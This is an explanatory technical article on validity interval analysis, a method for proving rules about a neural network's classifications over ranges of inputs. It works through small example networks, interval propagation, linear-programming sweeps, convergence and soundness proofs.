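# Validity interval analysis: proving rules about a neural network over ranges of inputs

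## What it means for a rule to hold over a range of inputs

Validity interval analysis is a method for proving that a trained neural network puts every input within a stated range into the same class. It sets intervals within which the outputs of the network's units must lie, then checks whether any input could satisfy all of those intervals at once. A successful proof yields an if-then rule, such as "if the temperature lies between 20 and 25 and the pressure is below 3, the network classifies the input as 'safe'". The rule covers infinitely many inputs and has no exceptions. Sebastian Thrun introduced the method in a technical report and described it two years later in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995).

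The method belongs to a field called rule extraction, which tries to restate what a network has learned in a form people can read. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first such method to 1988 and count 81 since. These methods are needed because people normally learn about a network by feeding it an input and looking at the output, which shows only what the network does for that one input.

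### A small network

A feedforward network passes numbers in one direction, from input units through hidden units to output units. The number a unit puts out is its activation; for an input unit, that is just the input value. Every other unit multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The total is the unit's net input. Writing x_k for the activation of unit k, w_ik for the weight from unit k to unit i, and θ_i for the bias of unit i:

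net_i = Σ_k w_ik x_k + θ_i

The unit then applies a transfer function to its net input. Thrun's networks use the logistic function, σ(net) = 1 / (1 + e^(−net)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the net input is 0.

A made-up network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output unit is enough to show most of what matters:

h1 = σ(4x1 + 4x2 − 2)

h2 = σ(4x1 + 4x2 − 6)

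output = σ(6h1 − 6h2 − 2)

For the input (1, 0), the hidden units have net inputs of 2 and −2 and activations of 0.881 and 0.119. The output unit then has a net input of 2.57 and an activation of 0.929. With a single output unit, the usual convention is to assign the input to class C if the output exceeds a threshold, say 0.5. With one output unit per class, the convention is to choose the class whose unit has the largest activation.

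With the threshold at 0.5, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) belong to C, while (0, 0) and (1, 1), which both give an output of 0.214, do not. So at the four corners the network computes whether exactly one of the two inputs is on. This is the exclusive-or problem, which no network without hidden units can solve.

### Rules, boxes and guarantees

One interval for each input variable defines a box (Thrun's "hypercube"), which is a rectangle when there are two inputs. A rule has the form "if the input lies in this box, the network's class is C". *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) gives the modern general version, in which a condition on the input implies a condition on the output for all inputs, so a single exception makes the rule false.

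*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives the simplest worked case, a single unit with five inputs that are each true (1) or false (0). The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. The unit uses a hard threshold instead of the logistic function, so it outputs 1 if its net input is above 0 and 0 otherwise. One rule for this unit is "if x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false, the output is 1". With the bias, those three conditions bring the net input to 6 + 4 − 0 − 9 = 1. The rule leaves x3 and x4 open, but x3 can add only between 0 and 4, and x4 adds nothing because its weight is 0. The net input therefore always lies between 1 and 5, so the output must be 1.

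Without the condition on x5, the rule no longer guarantees that the unit turns on. If x5 is true and x3 is false, the net input is 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3 and the unit outputs 0. The possible net inputs now run from −3 to 5, on both sides of the threshold. Dropping x2 instead gives the same range, and dropping x1 gives −5 to 5, so the rule needs all three conditions. The unit has two more rules of this kind (x1, x2 and x3 all true; x1 and x3 true with x5 false). Together, the three rules cover all 8 inputs, out of 32 possible, that turn the output on.

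The same arithmetic works when the five inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, not just true or false. If x1 and x2 are at least 0.95 and x5 is at most 0.05, the worst case is 5.7 + 3.8 − 0.2 − 9 = 0.3. This is above 0, so the rule holds for every input within these limits. If the limits are loosened to 0.9 and 0.1, the worst case becomes −0.4 and the rule is false.

The same reasoning applies to networks with hidden layers, one layer at a time. In the exclusive-or network, consider the box where both inputs are between 0.35 and 0.65. Their sum is between 0.7 and 1.3, so the net input of h1 is at least 0.8 and its activation at least 0.690. The net input of h2 is at most −0.8 and its activation at most 0.310. The output unit's net input is then at least 6 × 0.690 − 6 × 0.310 − 2 = 0.28, and its activation at least 0.57, so every input in the box belongs to C. Craven credits Stephen Gallant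 with this method of testing a rule by propagating intervals forward through the network. Craven treats Thrun's method as a more powerful generalisation that also propagates constraints backward from the output and uses linear programming to compute the bounds.

A method is sound if it never certifies a false rule. The forward calculation is sound because its bounds can be too wide but never too narrow. A method is complete if it certifies every true rule, and the forward calculation is not complete. If we widen the box to run from 0.2 to 0.8, the rule is still true, but the lower bound on the output unit's net input falls to about −3.2, which neither proves nor disproves the rule.

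There is a general reason to expect trouble with completeness. Wurm proved that checking such rules is co-NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which pass on their net input if it is positive and put out 0 if it is not. Roughly, one bad input is enough to refute a rule, but nobody knows a procedure that confirms every true rule in a time that stays manageable as networks grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. (Wurm also writes that he knows of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules. Thrun's paper, thirty years older, contains one, though no analysis of how hard the problem is.)

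Coverage is the share of the input space, or of some set of examples, that falls inside at least one rule's box. The box from 0.35 to 0.65 covers 9% of the square of possible inputs, while the network assigns about 89% of the square to C. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call the share of examples covered "completeness".

Fidelity measures how often a rule agrees with the network, while accuracy measures how often a prediction agrees with the true answer. Suppose the true class is C whenever exactly one of the two inputs exceeds 0.5. The network classifies all four corners correctly, but in half of the certified box the inputs are both above 0.5 or both below it, so the true class there is not C. If inputs fall evenly over the box, the rule has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. The proof is still valid, but it shows that the network wrongly predicts C throughout that half of the box.

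### A derivative, a sample and a proof

A classification is stable around an input if small changes to the input don't change the class. Investigating stability with derivatives takes less computation than proving it. A derivative gives the rate at which the output changes as one input moves from a given point. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes a sensitivity-analysis method that explains classifications with local gradients (the derivatives for all the inputs, taken at one data point), which show the direction to move the point to change its label.

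At the centre of the exclusive-or network's square, (0.5, 0.5), both derivatives are exactly 0 because the effect through h1 cancels the effect through h2. The inputs still matter, since lowering both to 0.15 changes the class. A derivative describes the network only at the point where it is computed, so it doesn't limit how much the output can change farther away.

Sampling can test inputs that are far apart, but only finitely many of them. For example, the claim that every point in the box from 0.1 to 0.9 belongs to C is false in two small triangles, one at the corner (0.1, 0.1) and one at (0.9, 0.9), which together make up about 3% of the box. Someone who tries 20 random inputs has about a 55% chance of seeing only C. More samples raise the chance of finding a counterexample but never guarantee it.

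This problem affected one of the earliest rule-extraction methods, published by Saito and Nakano in 1988. Craven explains that their procedure tested a candidate rule by running the network on two inputs. The first switched on only the conditions that should be true, and the second also switched on the conditions that should be false. To save time, they also limited the number of conditions in a rule. If a correct rule needed x2, x3 and x4 all to be false but the limit allowed only two such conditions, the procedure could accept a false version that left out x4. Gallant's intervals avoid this error because they let any input that the rule does not mention take any allowed value.

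An interval proof covers every point in the box, including points nobody would think to test. But when it fails, it is less informative than the other two methods. The rule may be false, or the bounds may only have been too loose, whereas a sample that contradicts a rule is a counterexample one can inspect.

Zilke, in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, calls validity interval analysis "a kind of sensitivity analysis" that looks for input intervals over which the output is stable. This is fair as a first orientation, since both techniques examine how the output responds to changes in the inputs. Zilke also writes of "slightly varying" inputs, but the method does not require the variation to be small. One of the rules Thrun extracted from a network for a robot arm covers 17.1% of the space of possible arm positions. Sensitivity analysis also usually measures the effects of the inputs.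 Even the global kind in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which varies inputs through their whole range of values, ranks the inputs by their effect. Validity interval analysis does not measure which input matters most or how fast the output changes. It can certify that the class stays the same inside the box, though the output may still vary considerably on the right side of the threshold.

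### Rules for units and rules for networks

In the early 1990s, most rule extraction methods worked on one unit at a time. Craven calls these methods local. They treat each hidden and output unit as a switch that is either on or off, search for combinations of incoming signals that turn it on, and write each combination as a rule. They then chain the rules together until they lead from inputs to outputs. Working unit by unit reduces the search because the sign of a weight shows whether an input pushes a unit towards on or off. With n true-or-false inputs, there are 2^n candidate rules for a unit, compared with 3^n for a search over the whole network.

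Some networks were designed for this treatment. Towell and Shavlik started with a set of rules, which could be incomplete or partly wrong, translated it into a network, trained the network on examples, and turned the result back into rules. Units in such a network start out with meanings. A network trained from scratch often learns a distributed representation instead, in which a meaningful feature of the problem corresponds to a pattern of activation across many hidden units, and each unit helps represent several features. A rule for a single unit may therefore not describe anything a person would recognise.

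The on-off assumption causes a separate difficulty. Alexander and Mozer, who matched each unit's weights to the nearest symbolic template, acknowledged that some units operate in the middle part of the transfer function, where treating their output as true or false is not safe. The exclusive-or network has this problem. If its units are treated as switches, h1 is on when the inputs sum to more than 0.5, h2 is on when they sum to more than 1.5, and the output is on when h1 is on and h2 is off. The chained rule therefore assigns C to sums between 0.5 and 1.5, but the network assigns C to sums between about 0.34 and 1.66. At (0.2, 0.2), for instance, h1 has an activation of 0.401, which rounds to "off", but the output is 0.583 and the class is C. Even with a single hidden layer, the chained rule and the network give different classes on about 14% of the square.

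One remedy is to train networks so that their units behave like switches. Thrun objected that this would exclude most networks already built and discourage the distributed representations that many researchers credited for networks' ability to generalise. He instead left the network unchanged and analysed it as a whole. His method uses bounds on the hidden units' values but doesn't require anyone to interpret what each unit represents.

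This choice has made the method awkward to classify. The usual scheme goes back to *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). "Decompositional" methods extract rules for individual units, "pedagogical" methods treat the network as a black box and relate its inputs to its outputs, and "eclectic" methods mix the two. Several works, including Zilke's and *X-TREPAN* (2015), class validity interval analysis as pedagogical. But Zilke defines pedagogical methods as having access only to the network's outputs, and Thrun's method needs the weights. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) has the same conflict. On a single page, it describes pedagogical methods as independent of a network's internal structure and lists Thrun's among them, even though it describes his method as testing constraints on the network's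 activations.

The confusion probably arises because the label combines two questions, what the rules describe and what information the method requires. Zilke quotes a 1998 survey that defines pedagogical methods as those that view the network "as a single entity or alternatively as a black box", as if the two were equivalent. Thrun's rules do treat the network as a single entity, since they mention only inputs and the final class, but his procedure for proving them uses everything inside the network. El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify the method as eclectic, which fits better because their definition of that category includes methods that examine the units but state rules directly from inputs to outputs. Craven's term "global" avoids the problem because it refers only to the rules.

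*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced Trepan, an algorithm that queries a network with inputs and fits a decision tree to the classes it returns. Anyone who can submit inputs and see the resulting classes can use Trepan on any classifier, but the tree is only an approximation. Proving a rule by validity interval analysis requires knowing every weight and bias in the network.

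## How the intervals are narrowed layer by layer

The forward calculation used above for the exclusive-or network comes from Stephen Gallant's *Neural network learning and expert systems* (1993). Thrun's algorithm uses the same kind of bounds, but it also works backwards from the output towards the inputs, alternating between the two directions until the bounds stop improving.

### Gallant's forward propagation

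Suppose every unit k in one layer has an activation between a lower bound a_k and an upper bound b_k. The net input of unit i in the next layer is lowest when each activation with a positive weight is at its lower bound and each activation with a negative weight is at its upper bound:

lowest net_i = Σ_k min(w_ik a_k, w_ik b_k) + θ_i

Replacing min with max gives the highest net input. The logistic function always increases, so applying it to the lowest and highest net inputs gives the bounds on unit i's activation. The calculation can then move on to the next layer. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) still presents this formula as the basic way to bound the net inputs of a ReLU network.

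A second made-up network shows where the calculation falls short. It again has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output unit:

h1 = σ(4x1 + 4x2 − 4)

h2 = σ(−4x1 − 4x2 + 4)

output = σ(h1 + h2 − 0.9)

The input belongs to class C if the output exceeds 0.5, which happens when the output unit's net input is above 0. The net input of h2 is always the negative of the net input of h1, and for the logistic function σ(−net) = 1 − σ(net), so the two activations always add up to 1. The output unit's net input is therefore 0.1 for every input. This gives an activation of 0.525, so the class is always C.

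The forward calculation doesn't establish this, because its bounds on the output unit's net input lie on both sides of 0. Each hidden unit's net input runs from −4 to 4, so its activation runs from 0.018 to 0.982. The output unit's net input then has a lower bound of 0.018 + 0.018 − 0.9 = −0.864 and an upper bound of 0.982 + 0.982 − 0.9 = 1.064.

The lower bound is so low because it is calculated with both hidden units at 0.018 at once. But h1 falls to 0.018 only when both inputs are 0, and h2 only when both inputs are 1. Craven identifies this as the weakness of Gallant's test, which treats the hidden units' activations as independent from the hidden layer onward. That is unlikely to be true in most networks. As a result, the test may reject a general rule that is true and accept only a narrower version.

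More layers usually make this worse. The interval for a unit's net input is Σ_k |w_ik| (b_k − a_k) wide, so every incoming weight adds to it. Plate and colleagues report that in ReLU networks the bounds typically grow exponentially with the number of layers. In Thrun's networks, logistic activations stay between 0 and 1, so the intervals can widen only until they fill that range, and then they carry no information.

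Each weight adds width to the intervals, so removing weights narrows them. Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, compared more than 1,000 trained networks and found that pruning, which deletes weights or whole units, tightened the bounds, and that the effect built up with depth. But pruning changes what the network computes, so a rule proved for the pruned network may be false for the original.

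### What Thrun added

Thrun computes the bounds with linear programs, which find the largest or smallest value a weighted sum can take when its variables must satisfy a set of linear constraints. These constraints can come from the input or output side of the network, so the resulting intervals are tighter than those from forward propagation alone.

Working backward is useful because someone testing a rule can constrain both ends of the network. The rule's box limits the inputs. To test whether every input in the box belongs to C, the tester also requires the output to fall on the wrong side of the threshold, which in the example means at most 0.5, and looks for a contradiction. Gallant's calculation doesn't use any such requirement until it reaches the output. In Thrun's method, the requirement restricts the hidden units, and those restrictions limit the possible inputs.

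### One weight layer at a time

The algorithm starts by giving every unit a validity interval [a_i, b_i]. Input units get the intervals stated in the rule, and the output unit gets the interval for the opposite of the class the rule predicts. For a rule that predicts C in the example, that interval is [0, 0.5]. Thrun gives every other unit the interval [0, 1] because nothing is known yet about its activation.

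The algorithm then works on one weight layer at a time, which is the set of connections between two neighbouring layers of units. Thrun calls these two layers P (preceding) and S (succeeding). In the example, the first weight layer connects the inputs to the hidden units, and the second connects the hidden units to the output.

The logistic function is an obstacle here because it isn't linear, and linear programming can't handle it directly. Thrun gets round this by translating the interval of each unit in S into an interval for its net input. The inverse of the logistic function does the translation:

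σ⁻¹(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

An activation of 0.5 corresponds to a net input of 0, and an activation of 0.882 to about 2.01. No finite net input produces an activation of exactly 0 or 1, so those endpoints become minus infinity and plus infinity. The interval [0, 1] therefore places no constraint on a unit's net input. If the output must lie in [0, 0.5], its net input must be at most 0.

This translation works for any transfer function that never decreases, because an interval of activations then comes from an interval of net inputs. For example, a ReLU unit has an activation between 0 and 3 whenever its net input is 3 or less.

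If [a′_i, b′_i] stands for the translated interval of unit i, the constraints for the weight layer are:

a_k ≤ x_k ≤ b_k for every unit k in P

a′_i ≤ Σ_k w_ik x_k + θ_i ≤ b′_i for every unit i in S

The only unknowns are the activations x_k in the preceding layer, and every constraint is linear in them, so the constraints define a region with flat sides. If the region isn't empty, the largest and smallest values of a weighted sum over it occur at corners. Thrun finds these values with the simplex algorithm, a standard method that moves from corner to corner as long as a neighbouring corner improves the result.

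In the forward phase, the algorithm narrows the intervals of the units in S. For each unit, it finds the smallest and largest net inputs that satisfy all the constraints, then applies the logistic function to get new bounds on the unit's activation. This differs from Gallant's calculation because the constraints include the intervals of all the units in S. A limit on one hidden unit can restrict the possible inputs and so narrow the interval of another hidden unit in the same layer.

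The backward phase uses the same constraints to narrow the intervals of the units in P. For each unit, the algorithm finds the smallest and largest activation the constraints allow. It does not need the logistic function in this phase because the activations of P are the variables of the linear program.

After both phases, the algorithm moves to another weight layer. Neighbouring weight layers share a layer of units, so narrowing an interval in one tightens the constraints on the other. One sweep covers every weight layer once. Further sweeps carry restrictions through the whole network in both directions. Thrun describes the method for networks where each layer is fully connected to the next, but notes that it also applies to partially connected, non-layered and recurrent networks.

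Intervals never widen, because the algorithm replaces a bound only when the new one is tighter. Narrowing also never excludes a set of activations that the network could produce within the original intervals. Any such set satisfies every constraint in every weight layer, so it lies inside each region over which the algorithm takes a minimum or maximum. If a linear program has no solution, the original intervals are inconsistent, meaning that no run of the network can satisfy them all.

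### The example worked through

In the example, the inputs start with the interval [0, 1] and the output with [0, 0.5]. The first forward phase gives both hidden units the interval [0.018, 0.982], as Gallant's calculation did.

In the second weight layer, the requirement that the output be at most 0.5 becomes h1 + h2 − 0.9 ≤ 0, or h1 + h2 ≤ 0.9. Since h1 and h2 are each at least 0.018, each can be at most 0.9 − 0.018 = 0.882. In this linear program, the allowed pairs (h1, h2) form a triangle with corners at (0.018, 0.018), (0.882, 0.018) and (0.018, 0.882), and h1 is largest at the second corner.

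The second sweep returns to the first weight layer with these new limits. For h2 to be at most 0.882, its net input must be at most 2.01. The net input of h1 is the negative of h2's, so it must be at least −2.01, and h1 must therefore be at least 0.118. The linear program can derive this bound because both net inputs depend on the same x1 and x2. By symmetry, h2 must also be at least 0.118. In the second weight layer, the upper bound on each hidden unit then falls to 0.9 − 0.118 = 0.782.

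Each further sweep raises the lower bounds by 0.1 and reduces the upper bounds by 0.1:

| Sweep | Lower bound on h1 and h2 | Lower bound on the output's net input | New upper bound on h1 and h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | −0.864 | 0.882 |
| 2 | 0.118 | −0.664 | 0.782 |
| 3 | 0.218 | −0.464 | 0.682 |
| 4 | 0.318 | −0.264 | 0.582 |
| 5 | 0.418 | −0.064 | 0.482 |

After the fifth sweep, neither hidden unit can exceed 0.482, which is impossible because their activations must add up to 1. The algorithm detects this contradiction in the first weight layer at the start of the sixth sweep. The limit on h1 requires x1 + x2 to be at most 0.982, but the limit on h2 requires it to be at least 1.018. No input meets both conditions, so no input gives an output of 0.5 or less, and the class is always C.

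The intervals of the two inputs never change during this process. Until the contradiction appears, the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) satisfy all the constraints in the first weight layer, so each input on its own can still take any value from 0 to 1. However, the constraints confine the pair of inputs to an ever narrower strip around the line x1 + x2 = 1. Separate intervals for each input can't describe a diagonal strip, so only the intervals of the hidden units show this narrowing.

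### Conditions other than intervals

Linear programs accept any linear constraint, not just a lower and an upper bound for each unit. Craven points out that this lets Thrun's method test rules that Gallant's couldn't express. One example is an m-of-n rule, which applies when at least m of n listed conditions are true. If x1, x2 and x3 are true-or-false inputs represented by 1 and 0, "at least two of the three are true" becomes:

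x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2

If the second condition is that x2 is false, 1 − x2 replaces x2. The linear program also allows fractional values such as 0.7, which aren't legitimate inputs in this case. A proof that covers them also covers 0 and 1, but including them can make a true rule harder to prove.

Another example is a comparison between two output units, which is necessary when a network has one output unit per class. The logistic function preserves order, so output A has a higher activation than output B exactly when it has a higher net input. The condition that A be at least as active as B is therefore linear in the activations of the preceding layer:

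Σ_k (w_Ak − w_Bk) x_k + θ_A − θ_B ≥ 0

Separate intervals for A and B would express this less precisely. If both intervals ran from 0.3 to 0.6, they wouldn't show which activation was larger, even if A exceeded B for every input.

### How many linear programs a sweep takes

Each interval has two ends, and finding each end takes one linear program. For one weight layer, the algorithm therefore solves two linear programs for every unit in P and two for every unit in S. If the layers of units have sizes n_0, n_1, …, n_L, from the inputs to the outputs, a full sweep takes:

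2(n_0 + n_1) + 2(n_1 + n_2) + … + 2(n_(L−1) + n_L)

Hidden units count twice because they belong to two weight layers, in S for one and in P for the other. The example needs 2(2 + 2) + 2(2 + 1) = 14 linear programs per sweep. Five sweeps take 70 programs, and the 71st has no solution.

According to Thrun's paper, his robot-arm network had four input, five hidden and four output units, which gives 36 linear programs per sweep. (The arm has five joint angles according to the same paper, and five inputs would give 38 programs.) Each program is small. Those between the hidden and output layers have five variables and at most 18 constraints, a lower and an upper bound for each of the nine units.

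The method can take a lot of computation because every candidate rule needs its own run, and a run may take many sweeps. Thrun listed speed as its first limitation, since each linear program can be slow to solve, though he reported "reasonably fast convergence" in all his experiments. He also wrote that he had extracted rules from larger networks in reasonable time, but the paper gives no timings.

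Engineers now solve very similar problems for a different purpose. They train a network to stand in for a slow simulation, such as a model of a chemical plant, and search for the inputs that give the best output. The search software needs bounds on the net input of every ReLU unit, and it runs faster when those bounds are tight. One way to tighten them is to solve two optimisation problems per unit, one for each bound. Plate and colleagues note that these problems can include dependencies between units and known limits on the network's output, the same two sources of information that Thrun used.

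The methods differ mainly in how much of the network each problem includes. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) describes one procedure that uses a linear approximation of the entire network, so that limits on the output can directly affect any unit. Another leaves out all the layers after the unit being bounded, which makes the problems for early layers smaller but can prevent bounds on later layers from tightening those on earlier ones. Thrun's linear programs each include only one weight layer, and he relied on repeated sweeps to carry information between layers.

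*Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023) notes that finding the tightest possible bounds is NP-hard, which makes an efficient algorithm unlikely. Linear approximations give weaker bounds quickly, and forward propagation gives still weaker ones without solving any optimisation problem.

### How many sweeps are necessary

The intervals can only shrink, so they must eventually converge, but this doesn't determine how quickly. Maire (2000), in *On the convergence of validity interval analysis*, showed that a network with a single weight layer always needs only one run. The constraints already imply each new bound, so adding it doesn't remove any point from the region they describe, and solving the same linear programs again gives the same answers.

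With several weight layers, one sweep may not be enough, because a bound found in one layer can help tighten the bounds in the next. Maire found that the refinement then has an "exponential average rate of convergence", meaning that each round typically reduces the remaining distance to the final answer by some constant factor. The distance soon becomes small unless that factor is close to 1. Some cases converge much more slowly than the average, including the network with the mirrored hidden units.

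The proof can take many sweeps when the network stays close to the boundary between the classes. If the bias is −(1 − m) instead of −0.9, the output unit's net input is m for every input. So m measures the distance from the boundary, and the class is always C when m is positive. The opposite class would require h1 + h2 to be at most 1 − m, and each sweep now reduces the upper bounds by m. The bounds must fall from 0.982 to about 0.5, so the proof takes about 0.48/m sweeps. The contradiction appears in sweep 49 when m = 0.01 and in sweep 483 when m = 0.001. Reaching sweep 483 takes more than 6,700 linear programs, even though the network has only five units.

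Every extra decimal place in m multiplies the work by about ten. *The Complexity of Integer Bound Propagation* (2014) gives a similar example with two integer variables that each initially range from 0 to 100 million. The bounds shrink by one unit per iteration, so it takes 100 million iterations to show that the constraints have no solution. The problem is very short to write down, since the large numbers need only a few digits.

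But progress isn't always slow near the class boundary. In the exclusive-or network, validity interval analysis proves in the second sweep that every input in the box from 0.2 to 0.8 belongs to C, which the forward calculation couldn't prove. The forward phase gives h1 a lower bound of 0.401 and h2 an upper bound of 0.599. An output of at most 0.5 would require 6h1 − 6h2 − 2 ≤ 0, so h1 could exceed h2 by at most 1/3. Then h1 would be at most 0.932 and h2 at least 0.068. Those limits restrict the sum of the inputs to between about 0.85 and 1.15. For sums in that range, h1 is at least 0.799 and h2 at most 0.201, so the output unit's net input is at least 1.59. This contradicts the requirement that the net input be at most 0.

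The method is still fast when the box almost touches the boundary. If the box runs from 0.169 to 0.831, the output unit's net input at the worst corners is only 0.0037 above the threshold. The lower bound on h1 rises from 0.343 to 0.358 in the second sweep and to 0.580 in the third, and the contradiction appears in the fourth. The mirrored network would need about 130 sweeps with a margin that small.

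The difference comes from the shape of the logistic function, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. In the exclusive-or network, the upper bound on h1 starts near 0.99, where a small reduction in activation requires a large reduction in net input, which rules out many inputs. The lower bound on h2 rules out inputs at the other end of the range in the same way. This raises the lower bound on h1 by a large amount, because that bound is in the steep part of the curve. In the mirrored network, the two bounds sit at equally steep points, so lowering one hidden unit's upper bound by 0.1 raises the other's lower bound by exactly 0.1, and the gains never grow from one sweep to the next. Few trained networks are likely to have two hidden units that mirror each other this exactly, so the example is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

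For some problems of this general kind, the narrowing never finishes. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) considers the two equations x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − qx2 = 0, where q is between 0 and 1. The only solution is x1 = x2 = 0. Suppose both variables start between −1 and 1, and a procedure narrows their intervals using one equation at a time. The second equation reduces the interval of x1 to between −q and q, the first does the same for x2, and each further round multiplies both intervals by q again. The intervals keep shrinking toward 0 but never reach it. If q is 0.99, halving them takes 69 rounds.

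A linear program that includes both equations finds the solution immediately. Thrun's method has this advantage within a single weight layer because it considers all the layer's constraints together. It passes only the intervals from one weight layer to the next, so convergence across layers can still be slow.

Programs that narrow bounds repeatedly need a rule for when to stop. *An Algorithm-Independent Measure of Progress for Linear Constraint Propagation* (2021) explains that they usually stop once the relative improvement falls below a chosen tolerance, which guarantees that they finish but may leave the bounds wider than necessary. With a tolerance of 0.001, a program run on the mirrored network with m = 0.0005 would stop after the second sweep, which moves each hidden unit's bounds by only 0.0005, although about 960 more sweeps would have proved the rule. Stopping early cannot prove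 a false rule, because the intervals are still valid. But the result looks the same as it would if m were 0, in which case the output would be exactly 0.5, the rule would be false, and more sweeps would not narrow the intervals.

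## Why a contradiction proves a rule

Thrun proves a rule by assuming that it has an exception and deriving a contradiction, as in the example with the mirrored hidden units. If I is the rule's box and Θ is the output threshold, an exception to "I implies C" is an input in I whose output lies in [0, Θ]. Many current programs for verifying neural networks similarly combine a description of the network with the negation of the property to be proved, and search for an input that satisfies both.

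### Why the test never certifies a false rule

Suppose the rule did have an exception. Running the network on that input would give every unit an activation within its starting interval. Each refinement step sets a unit's new lower bound to the smallest value that satisfies the constraints, so the bound can't be higher than the unit's activation for the exception. In the same way, a new upper bound can't be lower. The exception's activations would therefore stay within the intervals at every step, and every linear program would have at least one solution. If any linear program has no solution, the rule has no exceptions.

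This argument fails if a bound cuts off a real run of the network. Thrun suggested that nonlinear optimisation over several weight layers at once could prove more rules, but cautioned that efficient techniques of this kind might produce rules that misdescribe the network. This can happen because a nonlinear optimiser can settle on a point that is lowest only among its neighbours. If the true minimum is lower, the reported bound is too high and may cut off a real exception. Linear programs don't have such false minima, but rounding errors can have a similar but smaller effect, so a careful implementation leaves a margin.

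### A slip in the original explanation

Thrun words the last step differently. He states that a contradiction proves the rule "I implies not C" incorrect, and infers from this that "I implies C" is true.

Refuting "I implies not C" does not prove "I implies C". "I implies not C" means that every input in the box lies outside C, so a single input in C makes it false. In the exclusive-or network, for example, the box from 0.1 to 0.9 contains the point (0.5, 0.5), which belongs to C, so "the box implies not C" is false. But "the box implies C" is also false, because the corner (0.1, 0.1) does not belong to C.

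The contradiction shows that no input in the box gives an output in [0, Θ], so every input in the box belongs to C. This is a stronger result than the failure of "I implies not C". The procedure is correct, and a few lines earlier Thrun gives the right criterion, that no input in the box may fall into the opposite class.

### When no contradiction appears

Zilke, citing Thrun's 1993 technical report, says the analysis either converges or produces a contradiction. In the negation test, a search that widens an interval should keep the wider version if the analysis produces a contradiction, because convergence only means that the refinement can make no further improvements. Zilke reverses this and describes a search that keeps the wider interval if the analysis converges.

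Convergence could also prove a rule if the tester left the output unconstrained and its final interval lay entirely above the threshold, but the test would then run without the information that comes from assuming the opposite class. On the network with two mirrored hidden units, the output's interval would settle at 0.297 to 0.743, which proves nothing, while the negation test proves that the class is always C.

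The negation test can also converge without settling anything. Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, four hidden units and a threshold of 0.5:

h1 = σ(4x1 − 2)

h2 = σ(−4x1 + 2)

h3 = σ(4x2 − 2)

h4 = σ(−4x2 + 2)

output = σ(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 + 0.5)

Here h1 and h2 always add up to 1, and so do h3 and h4. The output unit's net input is therefore always 0.5, its activation is always 0.622, and every input belongs to C.

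The refinement doesn't find this. It gives each hidden unit the interval [0.119, 0.881]. The opposite class would require h3 + h4 to exceed h1 + h2 by at least 0.5. The intervals allow that even with any one hidden unit fixed at either end of its interval, so none of the four intervals narrows. Only the output's interval changes, to [0.264, 0.5], and then the refinement stops.

Reversing the signs of the weights and biases of h2 and h4 makes h2 equal h1 and h4 equal h3. The refinement ends with the same intervals for every unit, but the rule is now false. At (0, 1), h1 and h2 are both 0.119, h3 and h4 are both 0.881, and the output is 0.264. The final intervals alone therefore aren't enough to tell which of the two networks produced them.

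Plain forward propagation has the same problem even with a single input. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small ReLU network that is robust (small changes to the inputs in question don't change their class), but interval arithmetic fails to prove it.

### Looking for a counterexample

A failed proof attempt can help find an exception to the rule, if there is one. Refining the intervals never discards exceptions, so any that exist must lie within the input intervals that remain at the end.

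Suppose we test the rule that every input to the exclusive-or network in the box from 0.1 to 0.8 belongs to C. The negation test finds no contradiction, but it narrows each input's interval to between 0.1 and about 0.237. The corner (0.1, 0.1) gives an output of 0.344, so the rule is false. The narrowing also makes exceptions easier to find by trying random points, because they fill half of the remaining box but only about 2% of the original.

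If the search finds no exception, the rule is still undecided. For the first of the two networks with four hidden units, a search could run forever without finding an exception, because none exists. A sensible program therefore reports each rule as proved, refuted by a particular input, or unknown. If it counted unknown rules as true, it could no longer guarantee that the rules it accepts are correct. Counting them as false discards true rules, which may leave the final set less general than it could be.

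### Exclusive-or with inputs that are on or off

According to Zilke, Thrun's report includes a network for the exclusive-or problem among its examples. The made-up exclusive-or network from earlier shows how the test works when each input can only be on (1) or off (0). Each input in a rule gets a single value, and every other input gets the whole interval from 0 to 1.

For the rule "if x1 is on and x2 is off, the class is C", the hidden units h1 and h2 have activations of 0.881 and 0.119. The opposite class would require h1 to be at most h2 + 1/3, or about 0.453. Since h1 is 0.881, this is a contradiction, and the rule is true. The table gives the results for this rule and several others, with rounded intervals.

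| Rule | What remains for the unmentioned input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x1 on and x2 off → C | Contradiction | Proved |
| x1 on and x2 on → not C | Contradiction | Proved |
| x1 on → C | x2 from 0.663 to 1 | False at (1, 1) |
| x1 on → not C | x2 from 0 to 0.663 | False at (1, 0) |
| x1 off → C | x2 from 0 to 0.337 | False at (0, 0) |
| x1 off → not C | x2 from 0.337 to 1 | False at (0, 1) |

In each of the last four rows, the remaining interval contains only one value that an on-off input can take, so one run of the network is enough to check the rule. The network has no true rule that mentions only x1, and by symmetry none that mentions only x2.

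### Rules that count conditions

The soundness proof also works for m-of-n rules and other rules with linear conditions on the inputs, because any exception to such a rule must satisfy those conditions too.

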